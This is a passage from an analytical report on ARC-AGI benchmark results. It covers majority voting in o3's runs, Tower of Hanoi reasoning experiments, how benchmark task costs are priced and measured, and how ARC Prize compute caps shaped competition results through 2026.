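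The vote is a better reason to think that the high-compute run was not brute force either. If Mitchell is right about how o3's final answer was chosen, a correct grid that turned up once in 1,024 samples would have lost. The run could succeed only on puzzles where the correct grid was among the most common answers. Suppose o3 produces the correct grid in 30 percent of its samples and its most common wrong grid in 20 percent. With six samples, the wrong grid will often tie or win, but with 1,024 the expected count is 307 to 205 and the correct grid almost never loses. The extra samples make it clearer which answer o3 produces most often, but they don't help a correct answer that it produces only rarely.

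More votes would probably not have solved the remaining puzzles, and much of the $456,000 may have been unnecessary. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, accuracy from voting stopped improving at around 100 samples. If o3 behaved similarly, ARC Prize could have gotten most of the gain for about a tenth of the price. This is a guess, because the announcement gives no scores between 6 and 1,024 samples.

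### Passing a test by looking up the answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a more extreme version of the worry about brute force. He imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Block's machine stores every sensible conversation short enough to fit in the test and looks up each reply. It would pass, yet it would plainly not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. In this report's terms, that makes intelligence a matter for method claims.

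The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that no such machine could exist, because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A table covering every possible exchange of *n* bits needs 2^*n* entries. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) cites an estimate that any observable process can involve at most about 10^122 bits. The table passes that limit at roughly 405 bits, or about 50 characters of ordinary computer text. Leaving out nonsense conversations makes the table much smaller, but it still grows exponentially. A real machine that passes a long test must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, and the pass is evidence of a more interesting method.

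Aaronson, also a computer scientist, instead uses the table to argue that any claim that machines cannot pass the test has to be about resources. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table covering all such exchanges is absurdly large but finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. A skeptic therefore has to argue that any such program would need an astronomical amount of time, memory or code, or concede that a machine might pass and argue that passing isn't enough. Aaronson was reluctant to go further and say that an efficient program would be conscious where a table would not.

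His argument applies to any finite test, including ARC-AGI, since a large enough table could hold the answer to every possible puzzle. So the claim that no machine could do the task with unlimited resources is trivially false if taken literally. The sensible version of the claim covers any amount of computation that someone could actually assemble, and the o3 runs were comfortably within that limit.

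Under Shieber's argument, the compute a system uses is also evidence of how it succeeded. The further its resources fall below what exhaustive search would need, the less plausible it is that exhaustive search explains the success. o3 used about 57 million tokens per puzzle in the high-compute run, far fewer than the 10^900 ways of colouring a large grid. This gap is weaker evidence against exhaustive search than it seems, because a solver can search over short rules instead of finished grids. There are far fewer short rules, which is how simple enumeration got as far as it did.

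Low inference compute does not rule out a lookup table either, which uses memory to avoid computation, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out. To rule out lookup, a tester has to consider the system's size and training data as well as the compute it uses for each answer.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the rule for choosing the next move stays simple.

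Shojaee and colleagues asked several reasoning models to write out the full list of moves, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and eventually fell to about zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that these models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

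Critics objected to the form of the task. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 64,000-token limit allows about 12 disks, so failures on larger puzzles would show only that the answer did not fit. Some outputs stopped early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models he tried were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran few trials.

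The objection about length explains only some of the failures. Lawsen himself notes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases above 12 disks and added that the first wrong move usually comes at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, which is too early for a limit on answer length to explain. They rejected the test with programs because standard code for this puzzle is probably in the training data, and because they wanted to study how a model carries out the steps itself. Their claim is about method, so printing the right moves with a program does not refute it.

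Lawsen was clearly right about another of their puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The cases with six or more pairs had no solution, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, and pointed out that most failures began at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

One follow-up experiment shows how much "collapse" can depend on the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with randomness switched off, but succeeded 18.2 percent of the time with normal sampling. If that rate is right, 15 samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including a correct solution, and a few lines of code could find it by checking the moves. The failure at eight disks was therefore partly due to a limited budget. With more disks, the models failed at every budget the researchers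 tried, but they analysed only 25 samples for each model and number of disks. A model with a true success rate of 11 percent would still fail all 25 about one time in twenty.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software passed that position to the next call.

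For each move, the software sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any reply that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because long replies usually meant the model had become confused. Most moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds. The finished solution contained no errors.

Sampling whole solutions would have been hopeless. In preliminary tests, GPT-4.1 mini got about 0.22 percent of single moves wrong. At that rate, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly in one pass is 0.9978^1,048,575, or about 1 in 10^1,003. No one could draw enough samples to find such a solution, even with a perfect verifier. Voting on each move changes this completely. If a move is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, an answer that must lead by *k* votes is correct with probability

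1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Requiring a two-vote lead on each move gives less than a 1 percent chance of finishing without a mistake, while requiring a three-vote lead raises that chance to about 99 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times, but in the full run some moves had unusually high error rates. Discarding suspicious replies helped most with these moves.

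Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that this setup would cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. The cheapest model they considered, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost about $1,700, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about $71,000, because its higher error rate meant it needed many more votes. A conventional program solves the Tower of Hanoi for practically nothing, but the researchers accepted the expense because they wanted to know whether language models could carry out a very long procedure reliably.

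The answer refutes the claim that small errors must derail any system made of language models within a few hundred steps, at least for budgets above a few thousand dollars. The researchers also claim that a single-agent system could not have achieved the result. That holds only if the single agent has to write out the moves itself, since Lawsen's experiment suggests that one model could have solved the puzzle by writing a program.

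Shojaee and colleagues' finding about a single model working through the whole puzzle in one run still holds for the models they tested. The strategy in the prompt cannot fully explain why Meyerson and colleagues succeeded where those models failed, because Shojaee and colleagues also supplied a strategy and saw no benefit. Splitting up the work and voting on each step probably accounted for most of the difference.

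The result also does not address the claim that language models cannot work out how to solve such a problem. People chose the strategy and decided what would count as a step, and Cognizant's own summary of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), calls the achievement "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues had only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers, for tasks in which the models must also find the plan.

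## How is the cost of a task measured, and can the figure be trusted?

The million-move Tower of Hanoi run used GPT-4.1 mini, which had a published price, so the researchers could estimate the cost before they started. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 never went on sale, so ARC Prize knew how many tokens the model had used but had to assume a price to convert them into dollars. It has changed that assumption twice.

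### One run at three prices

The current figure for the high-compute run comes from a single multiplication. On the 100 semi-private puzzles o3 used 5.7 billion tokens, and since 10 December 2025 ARC Prize has charged them at o3-pro's price:

5,700 million tokens × $80 per million = $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

ARC Prize's first estimate used a lower price. It put the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, which works out to about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the high-compute run but said it used roughly 172 times as much computation. That implies a little over $3,000 per task, the figure that then circulated.

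In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which cost ten times as much per token. This raised the estimate for the high-compute run to around $30,000 per task. Mike Knoop argued that o1-pro was a closer match because of how much computation it used to answer (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). The table below applies each price to the same two token counts.

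| Price used | Per million tokens | Low-compute run | Per task | High-compute run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $3,420,000 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize has not applied the latest price everywhere. The odd figure in its results table, $66,772 for the low-compute run on the public puzzles, is ten times the original $6,677, so it must be left over from the o1-pro price. Taken at face value, the table implies that o3 cost an average of $167 per public puzzle and $26 per semi-private one, although the public puzzles were easier and took fewer tokens. In January 2026, a month after the latest change, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) still gave $200 per task for the low-compute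 run and $20,000 for the high-compute run. Those figures are also inconsistent with each other, because the second is 100 times the first but the high-compute run used about 170 times as many tokens.

It is hard to say which price is most accurate. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so its price would also have been only an approximation. The o1-pro price may well have been too high. A company might charge more per token for a "pro" model because the model makes several attempts at each question but the user is billed for the tokens of only one. The 5.7 billion tokens already include all 1,024 samples per puzzle, so such a price would count the extra attempts twice. The o3-pro price may have the same problem, though the possible error is smaller in dollars.

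The choice of price changed at least one expert's opinion of the model. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, had argued that o3's cost made it less impressive than it first appeared, and many people replied that the price would soon fall. In April 2025 he reported that it had instead risen tenfold. On ARC Prize's first chart of score against cost, o3 had seemed to break the trend of the earlier o1 models, but on the revised chart it was barely above that trend, and Ord became less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. Using the o3-pro price reverses most of that shift. Ord read the chart correctly, but o3's position on it was based on a different model's price.

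A drop in a run's reported cost doesn't necessarily mean that the result has become cheaper to achieve. The reported cost of the high-compute run fell by a factor of 7.5 between March and December 2025, but nobody had found a cheaper way to get the score. Showing a real fall in cost requires a new run that does as well for less money.

### Did the low-compute run stay under $10,000?

ARC Prize's public leaderboard has a $10,000 limit. The low-compute run was within that limit at the first price, cost twice the limit at the second, and was within it again at the third. If the parties to a bet had agreed to follow ARC Prize's current price, someone who bet in 2024 that no language model could score 75 percent for under $10,000 would have lost at the first price, won at the second, and lost at the third.

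ARC Prize did not remove the run when the estimate went over the limit. The revised chart that Ord discussed still included it at $200 per task. According to Gülen, Knoop said o3 was still on the leaderboard, labeled "preview", because its real price was uncertain. In late April, ARC Prize again said the run had been eligible.

The high-compute run was missing from the revised chart. ARC Prize's testing policy limits the cost of a whole run to $10,000, and even at the lowest of the three prices, the high-compute run cost 34 times that limit, so it had never been eligible. Ord presumed that the limit was per task and that the run's new cost had exceeded it.

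Whether a run qualifies also depends on which puzzles the cost limit covers. The testing policy now applies the limit only to the semi-private run. If the limit also covered the public puzzles, the low-compute run's counted cost would be about $8,700 at the original price and $11,560 at the current one, so it would have qualified in 2024 but would fail today.

At all three prices, o3's high-compute run cost far more than the $10,000 limit, and both runs cost more per puzzle than the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people. The conclusion that o3 reached 75 percent within the limit is less secure, because it fails at one of the three, the o1-pro price. I would still accept it, since that price is the one most likely to be too high.

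### Margins and cached tokens

A model's published price differs from what the provider spends on computation. ARC Prize uses retail prices and does not estimate providers' own costs. A retail price includes any profit the provider makes, and it may be set below cost to win customers. Retail prices are fine for deciding whether a buyer could afford the result, but they are a weaker guide to how much computation the task needs, since a company can change its prices without changing the model.

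The same tokens can also cost different amounts depending on how the provider handles them. An AI agent working through a long task usually resends its whole history to the model at every step. The provider can keep a processed copy of that history, called a cache, and charge much less for reading it again.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, saw how much caching affects cost when he tested coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, in which players have to discover the rules of simple games. At the list prices he used, a million tokens cost $30 for GPT-5.5's output, $5 for new input, and 50 cents for cached input. If an agent reads 100 million tokens during a game and writes 1 million, the game costs about $103 when the provider caches 95 percent of the input and $530 when it caches nothing.

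Rodionov ran his agents through ChatGPT subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee, and projected what the work would cost through the API, which gives programs access to a model and charges by the token. In preliminary tests, the API cost about five times his projection because far fewer of the tokens came from the cache, so he chose not to convert his results into dollars.

His nine subscriptions cost $1,800 in total. The main study alone had 400 playthroughs (complete attempts at a game), so he paid no more than $4.50 for each on average. Someone repeating the work through the API would pay a very different amount, and both figures would be correct.

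### Failed calls

Johan Land, an independent researcher, reported that a system cost nearly twice as much per task on one set of puzzles as on another. His paper, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), describes a solver that collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from three companies' models and then uses GPT-5.2 to compare the reasoning behind them. It scored 76.1 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $19.69 per task, and 72.9 percent on the semi-private ones at $38.99 per task.

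Land attributes the difference mainly to unreliable service. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 (16 percent) succeeded. He suspects the semi-private run went at least as badly, but ARC Prize conducted it and he could not inspect the logs.

Failed calls are a plausible cause, but the failure rate alone is not enough to work out how much money they wasted. A request that the provider refuses because of heavy traffic normally costs nothing, whereas one that breaks off midway may already have used many tokens. The semi-private run also lacked the tools that let models run and correct their own code. Those tools accounted for much of the spending in the public run, so the semi-private run should have been cheaper. Either the failures were very expensive, or something else also raised the cost. For example, the solver stops early when its first few answers agree,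 which may have happened less often in the semi-private run.

Land regards $19.69 as the more representative figure and uses it to argue that his system is cheaper than a rival that cost $30.57 per task. The comparison is unfair to the rival because its figure comes from the semi-private puzzles, on which Land's system cost $38.99. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human panel at $17 per task, so Land's system cost slightly more than people by the lower figure and more than twice as much by the higher one.

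The cost of a task should exclude failed calls when the figure is meant to show what the method needs in principle, but include them when it is meant to show what a customer would pay or whether the task fits a fixed budget, because failed calls have to be paid for too.

A "task" can mean a whole puzzle or a single test grid. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have two or three test grids, so the 120 public puzzles contain 167 grids. Land's total of $2,390 comes to about $20 per puzzle or $14 per grid. Both averages include puzzles the system got wrong, so the expected cost of one correct answer, called the cost-of-pass, is higher.

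### Development and abandoned runs

A cost per task usually covers one successful run and excludes earlier spending. Land spent several months designing his solver and adjusted it using the 1,000 training puzzles and the 120 public evaluation puzzles. A full run cost about $2,400, which he gives as his reason for not repeating it or testing most of the parts separately. His figure of $19.69 per task excludes his experiments during development. Similarly, we can't infer the cost of training o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles from the price of its tokens, and ARC Prize's rules for outside entries do not limit spending on training the underlying models.

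How much a development expense adds to the cost of each task depends on how many tasks share it. Suppose building a harness, the software around the model, takes $30,000 of labour (an invented figure). That adds $250 per puzzle if it is spread over 120 test puzzles, far more than the computation costs, but only 3 cents if it is spread over a million. Charging the whole cost of training a general-purpose model to one test would be as odd as adding the cost of a person's schooling to the $5 for solving a puzzle. A harness useful only for that test is different, because no other work shares its cost.

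Runs that produce no score are easier to overlook. Most of the released o3's answers at the high setting never arrived, so ARC Prize left the run off the leaderboard. Its policy is to disclose such omissions, but the money spent on such a run isn't included in any listed system's cost per task.

Dropping failed runs can distort scores too. Rodionov's playthroughs took a median of about four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours. Struggling agents take longer, so a crash is more likely to interrupt them. Repeating only the interrupted playthroughs would have given the agents a second chance at games they were doing badly on. He therefore decided to discard the whole set of 25 games and start again if any game failed beyond recovery. This happened once, when the host machine restarted. The rule avoids this bias, but it means the study cost more than the runs in the results.

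### Tokens, operations, energy and time

Researchers could avoid price lists by measuring a run in a unit other than money. The table below compares the two o3 runs with a person solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The row for computing operations is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published o3's size.

| Measure, per puzzle | Low-compute run | High-compute run | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, at the current listed price | $27 | $4,560 | about $5 |
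| Tokens | 335,000 | 57 million | no equivalent |
| Computing operations, if o3 uses 100 billion parameters per token | 7 × 10^16 | 1 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^16, very roughly |
| Electricity or food energy | not published | not published | a few cents' worth |
| Elapsed time | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes | about 30 seconds |

Token counts have the advantage of staying the same when prices change. They are less useful for comparing models, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and models divide text into tokens differently. Input and output tokens also take different amounts of computation.

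Rodionov tried to deal with the last problem by counting "cost tokens":

cost tokens = cached input / 60 + new input / 6 + output.

The weights come from OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so this unit also depends on a price list, but one that he holds fixed. When he later tested GPT-5.6, he kept the old formula so that readers could compare the results, and warned that it did not reflect the new model's prices.

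Token counts don't allow a comparison with people. Ord calculated that in the high-compute run, o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, on puzzles his ten-year-old could do in about four minutes. This conveys the scale, but nobody knows how many words a child's thinking would amount to.

Counting floating-point operations (FLOP) comes closer to measuring the work done. The count doesn't depend on what the provider charges, and it allows comparisons between large and small models. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If we assume that o3 used 100 billion parameters per token, the low-compute run, at 335,000 tokens per puzzle, took 335,000 × 2 × 10^11, or about 7 × 10^16 operations per puzzle.

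The amount of computation a person uses is much less certain. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *o3 oh my*, put the brain at about 10^15 operations per second, which gives 3 × 10^16 for a 30-second puzzle. By this estimate, the low-compute run used only about twice as much computation as a person, and the high-compute run nearly 400 times as much. Either ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Cotra argued that because people use so much computation on these puzzles, an AI system might have to be well beyond human level in other ways before it could solve them for ten cents each.

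Energy can serve as a common measure for people and machines because both use it. ARC Prize compared the "mere cents in energy" a person uses to solve a puzzle with o3's price of $27. But a retail price also covers chips, buildings and staff, so the person's energy use should be compared with o3's electricity use, for which ARC Prize gave no figure. The energy needed for a given computation also depends on the hardware, so the same run could use less on newer chips.

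Elapsed time is easy to compare with the time a person takes, and it matters to anyone with a deadline. But it is a poor measure of effort, because a company can finish sooner by using more machines at once, as OpenAI must have done in the high-compute run. Delays can also make a task look like more work than it was. Rodionov's software waited 30 minutes before restarting an agent that seemed to have frozen, and the wait counted towards the length of the playthrough.

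Money is still the most practical of these units for comparing AI with people, because both kinds of work have a market price. Tokens are a better lasting record of what a run used, provided that the report names the model and separates new input, cached input and output. A careful report would give both, with the date of the price list. ARC Prize published o3's token counts, so outsiders can tell that the jump from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle was only a change in price.

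## Why do the ARC prizes cap compute, and what happened under the caps?

ARC Prize's yearly competitions avoid most of the trouble with prices by giving every entry the same machine for the same number of hours. Entrants upload their software to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs it on hidden puzzles. The target from 2024 to 2026 was a score of 85 percent. No team won the Grand Prize for reaching it in 2024 or 2025. Four teams passed it in 2026, apparently some months after commercial systems had done so without a compute cap.

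### Why the organisers limit compute

The ARC prizes cap compute mainly because the organisers believe that solving ARC-AGI by brute force would not show intelligence. Chollet and colleagues write, "Intelligence is about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively." If so, a contest meant to reward intelligence has to limit compute enough to rule out exhaustive search.

The organisers had some evidence for this worry. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in the 2020 contest together solved 49 percent of the private puzzles, mostly through variations on brute-force program search.

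Simple search had been enough for those puzzles in 2020, so a tighter cap would not have helped much. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers therefore dropped every evaluation puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved, and designed new ones to resist search. The 2020 winner scores 17 percent on the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6 percent on the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The score of the 2024 winner, which relies on a trained neural network, also fell steeply, from 56 to 2.5 percent. The new puzzles were harder for both kinds of system, so the drop in scores doesn't show that they resist brute force in particular.

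The cap also ignores most of the computation behind an entry, because it covers the run and not the training that came before. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, worked out how much difference this makes for one very small network, which has 7 million parameters where large language models have billions. Training it takes about 48 hours on four H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. The 2025 competition allowed 12 hours on four L4s, a much weaker chip. An L4 does roughly an eighth as much work per hour and the run was a quarter as long, so an entrant had

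1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32

of the computation needed to train the network during the run. The obvious solution was to train it at home and upload the result, which the rules allowed without any limit.

Capping compute only during the run fits awkwardly with Chollet's definition of intelligence, which discounts skill that comes from built-in knowledge or a lot of training. The cap rules out long searches, but entrants can still bring as much knowledge as will fit on the machine. To counter that advantage, the organisers rely on keeping the puzzles secret and making each one different.

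Cost is another reason for the rules. In 2025 teams submitted 15,154 entries. If each had used its full allowance, which ARC Prize valued at about $50, the computing would have cost around $760,000. With an allowance of $10,000 per entry, it would have cost over $150 million.

Entries must also run offline, to protect the hidden puzzles. The rule also excludes every model that a company offers only through its own servers, including the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however little they cost to use. Winners must publish their code so that other researchers can build on it.

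### The rules from 2024 to 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Chips | one P100 | four L4s | four L4s |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Internet access | no | no | no |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 | $700,000 | $275,000 |
| Condition for the Grand Prize | 85% on the private puzzles | 85% on the private puzzles | best write-up of a solution |
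| Separate bonus for 85% | none | none | $150,000 |

Total prize money was $1.1 million in 2024, $1 million in 2025 and $2 million in 2026, when the larger share was for a new competition on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize said the 2025 machines supplied twice as much computation as the 2024 one. But a run in 2025 covered 240 puzzles (120 semi-private and 120 private), compared with 100 private puzzles in 2024, so the computation available per puzzle was slightly lower.

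In 2026, ARC Prize changed the rules to guarantee that some team would receive the Grand Prize, because it had decided to retire the ARC-AGI-2 competition after that year. When the competition opened in March, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page listed $425,000 for first place and a $200,000 bonus for the first solution to reach 85 percent. ARC Prize later revised the page to divide $275,000 among the eight highest scores, set aside another $275,000 as a Grand Prize for the best write-up, and cut the bonus to $150,000. Under either version, a team could have won the largest prize with a score well below 85 percent.

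ARC Prize published two different figures for the 2025 cost limit. On its competition page, it required a winner to reach 85 percent accuracy at a cost of about $2.50 per task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize reported a cost of 20 cents per task for the 2025 winner, which is lower than both figures.

The number of puzzles explains the smaller discrepancy. Each run had to cover both hidden sets, and $50 / 240 is about 21 cents, so the leaderboard's description seems to be based on only one set. The $2.50 figure is harder to explain, because it implies a budget of $300 for 120 puzzles or $600 for 240, far more than the machine was worth. It may have been a target that ARC Prize set before it chose the hardware, or a mistake. Either way, it didn't affect the competition, because an entry within Kaggle's limits could not have cost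 nearly that much.

The difference would matter to someone who had bet on whether AI could reach some score "within the ARC Prize limit". In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task on ARC-AGI-2, which is under $2.50 but ten times the Kaggle allowance.

### The leaderboard with a $10,000 limit

The public leaderboard, where commercial models compete, limits each run to $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. That is roughly 400 times the Kaggle allowance per puzzle.

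ARC Prize gives practical reasons for its $10,000 limit, not an argument about intelligence. It says that a small nonprofit cannot test every system because of cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure of the hidden puzzles. It refunds up to $2,500 of the computing bill for open-source submissions that beat the previous best. It also doesn't seem to treat the limit as absolute, since a run of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system that exceeds $10,000 has therefore broken ARC Prize's own testing rule, but we can infer little from that about whether its success should count.

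For most of 2024, the higher compute limit made little difference to scores. ARC Prize (2024) announced that scores on the public leaderboard had stayed close to those on Kaggle, even though entrants on the public leaderboard had 1,000 times the compute budget and could use the largest commercial models. That changed when OpenAI introduced o3, which could make much better use of extra computation.

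### Results under the cap

A team called MindsAI got the highest score in the 2024 competition, 55.5 percent, but chose not to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 percent. The record when the competition began was 33 percent. Like Jack Cole's earlier entry, the ARChitects' software retrained its model on each new puzzle. This retraining uses inference compute, so even the capped competition rewarded doing more work per puzzle, within the 12-hour limit.

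In 2025 the organisers switched to ARC-AGI-2 and scores fell. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 24.03 percent at 20 cents per task. The winning team, NVARC, had extended the ARChitects' method and trained its models on many artificial puzzles. The second and third teams scored 16.53 and 12.64 percent.

Commercial systems did better at that point but cost much more. The table below uses the figures ARC Prize (2025) published in December. Its last column gives the cost-of-pass, which is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

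| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, under the cap | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |

NVARC was scored on the private puzzles and the others on the semi-private ones, but the organisers matched the two sets closely enough that scores should differ by less than a point. The costs are less comparable, because NVARC's cost is the value of the hardware and the others are retail prices for tokens.

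Poetiq, a start-up, had written software that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. This added 23 points to the score and multiplied the cost by 38. The capped entry had by far the lowest cost per correct answer, but there were puzzles that only the expensive systems solved.

A year later, scores under the caps had nearly quadrupled. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed 85 percent and shared the $150,000 bonus, although the published rules had reserved it for the first team to do so. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score and reports that he received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

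Faisal writes that passing 85 percent unlocked the Grand Prize. That was the rule in earlier years, but in 2026 ARC Prize would have paid the Grand Prize even if no one had passed 85 percent. If someone had bet in 2024 that no AI system would win the ARC Grand Prize by the end of 2026, they would lose on a literal reading because of the payment alone. The scores are much better evidence than the payment that the bettor was wrong about AI.

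### How one entry fitted a large model onto four small chips

The winning entries had to run offline, so they could only use models whose parameters were free to download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on one such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the semi-private puzzles used for the competition's public leaderboard, but scores on the private puzzles decided the prizes.

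The first difficulty was memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model of this size takes up about 352 gigabytes. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and four of them have 96. Frieder's system deals with this partly by "pruning" the model. The model consists largely of many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few are active for any token, and pruning removes some of them. The system then stores the remaining experts at three bits per parameter. Even without any pruning, 176 billion parameters at three bits would need only

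176 billion × 3 / 8 = 66 gigabytes.

Storing a model this roughly makes it less accurate. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Frieder used distillation, which trains the compressed model to imitate the original.

The second difficulty was time. If a run still covered 240 puzzles, as in 2025, 12 hours allowed an average of three minutes per puzzle using all four chips. Several agents work independently on each puzzle, writing and testing programs that might carry out the transformation. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Much of Frieder's engineering went into running all these agents at once without wasting work. For example, the software keeps an agent's history when the agent stops to run a program, so the model does not have to process it again. A small, fast model also predicts the next few tokens, so the large model only has to check them.

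This roughly resembles Greenblatt's 2024 method with GPT-4o, which exceeded the compute limit at the time. Two years later, a similar approach stayed within the limit on a harder set of puzzles because the model was much better and the software used the hardware more efficiently.

Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and inference, not to any single one. The previous winter, in their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues had judged that reaching 85 percent accuracy on puzzles of this type was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap would take "fundamental science and new ideas". Within a year, entries had met the competition's requirements for both accuracy and efficiency. Frieder's seems to have done so mostly through good engineering applied to somebody else's model. That doesn't settle whether new ideas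 were needed, since Chen or another team may have had one that mattered more.

### How long capped entries took to catch up

ARC-AGI-2 allows only a rough estimate of the time between the first success at any price and the first success under the cap. Submissions for 2026 closed on 2 November, so capped entries had passed 85 percent by then, some possibly months earlier.

Uncapped systems had reached 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by early December 2025. In a 25 December update to *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the technology news site The Decoder reported that Poetiq had scored 75 percent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 per task. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out in late March 2026, The Decoder was calling ARC-AGI-2 "saturated", meaning the best systems had little left to gain on it.

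| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Reached without the cap | Reached under the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | about December 2025 | by 2 November 2026 | 11 months or less |
| 75% | about 25 December 2025 (public puzzles) | by 2 November 2026 | 10 months or less |
| 85% | probably between January and March 2026 | by 2 November 2026 | 7 to 10 months or less |

The last row assumes that "saturated" means some system had scored at least 85 percent on the test. All three delays are short compared with the time people had spent arguing about whether language models could do such puzzles at all.

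ARC-AGI-1 has no comparable figure. The high-compute run of o3 reached 87.5 percent in December 2024, but the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2 a few months later, so nobody was competing to match that score under a cap. The 2026 winners reached a higher score on harder puzzles 23 months after the o3 run. A cheap system could probably have matched o3 on the original puzzles well before then.

Before capped entries could catch up, some company had to release a good enough model for anyone to download, and entrants then had to make it run on four small chips. Such a release depends on business decisions as much as on technology. If the companies with the strongest models had published their parameters in 2025, the delay might have been much shorter, even with no change in what AI could do or how much computation it needed.

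### What an unclaimed prize showed

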